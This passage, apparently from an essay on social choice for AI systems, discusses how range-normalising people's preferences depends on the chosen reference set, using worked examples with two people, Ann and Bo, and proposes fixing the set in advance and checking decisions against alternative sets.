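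Scaling over whole plans has its own drawback. Suppose the system at the market must also decide whether to keep a ramp that Ann needs. The ramp is worth 90 to her, and Bo doesn't mind either way. Ann's range rises from 10 to 100, so Sunday opening is now worth only 0.09 on her scale, against 0.1 on Bo's. Bo gets his way on both Sundays and music. Ann keeps the ramp, which she would have kept anyway, but loses the other decision she cared about. If the system had left the ramp out of the plans it used for scaling, the market would have stayed open on Sundays.

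### Fixing the reference set in advance

People's weights would change with every sample or new task unless a designer fixed the reference set before the system generated any options. Peitler and Schlag's argument for consistent policy supports a set wider than each menu when a system makes a long series of related decisions. But if the set included everything a language model could write, some appalling text would be at the bottom of everyone's scale, and people's reactions to it would affect their influence over ordinary answers. A narrower set might contain only what the system is allowed to do, but then a change to its permissions could change people's weights.

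The designer also needs a reliable estimate of each person's best and worst results in the set. If the set is small, the designer can ask people directly. Otherwise, the designer can search for the options with the highest and lowest learned rewards, but such a search tends to find options that the learned function scores wrongly. An error at either end affects the person's scores for the other options. In the vacant site example, if the system overestimated Ann's range by 50%, it would choose the library instead of the market.

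The designer also needs a policy for new options. The designer can keep the old scale and allow scores below 0 or above 1. The stadium would then win with Ann's 2 points, so one person could move a total by more than one unit. Or the designer can extend the scale whenever an option falls outside it, though this may change earlier rankings.

It would also help to record the reference set with each decision and repeat the calculation with a few other reasonable sets. If the same option wins every time, people can disagree about the set without disagreeing about the decision. If the winner changes, somebody has to defend the choice of set, because the system can't settle which set to use by collecting more preferences over the same options.
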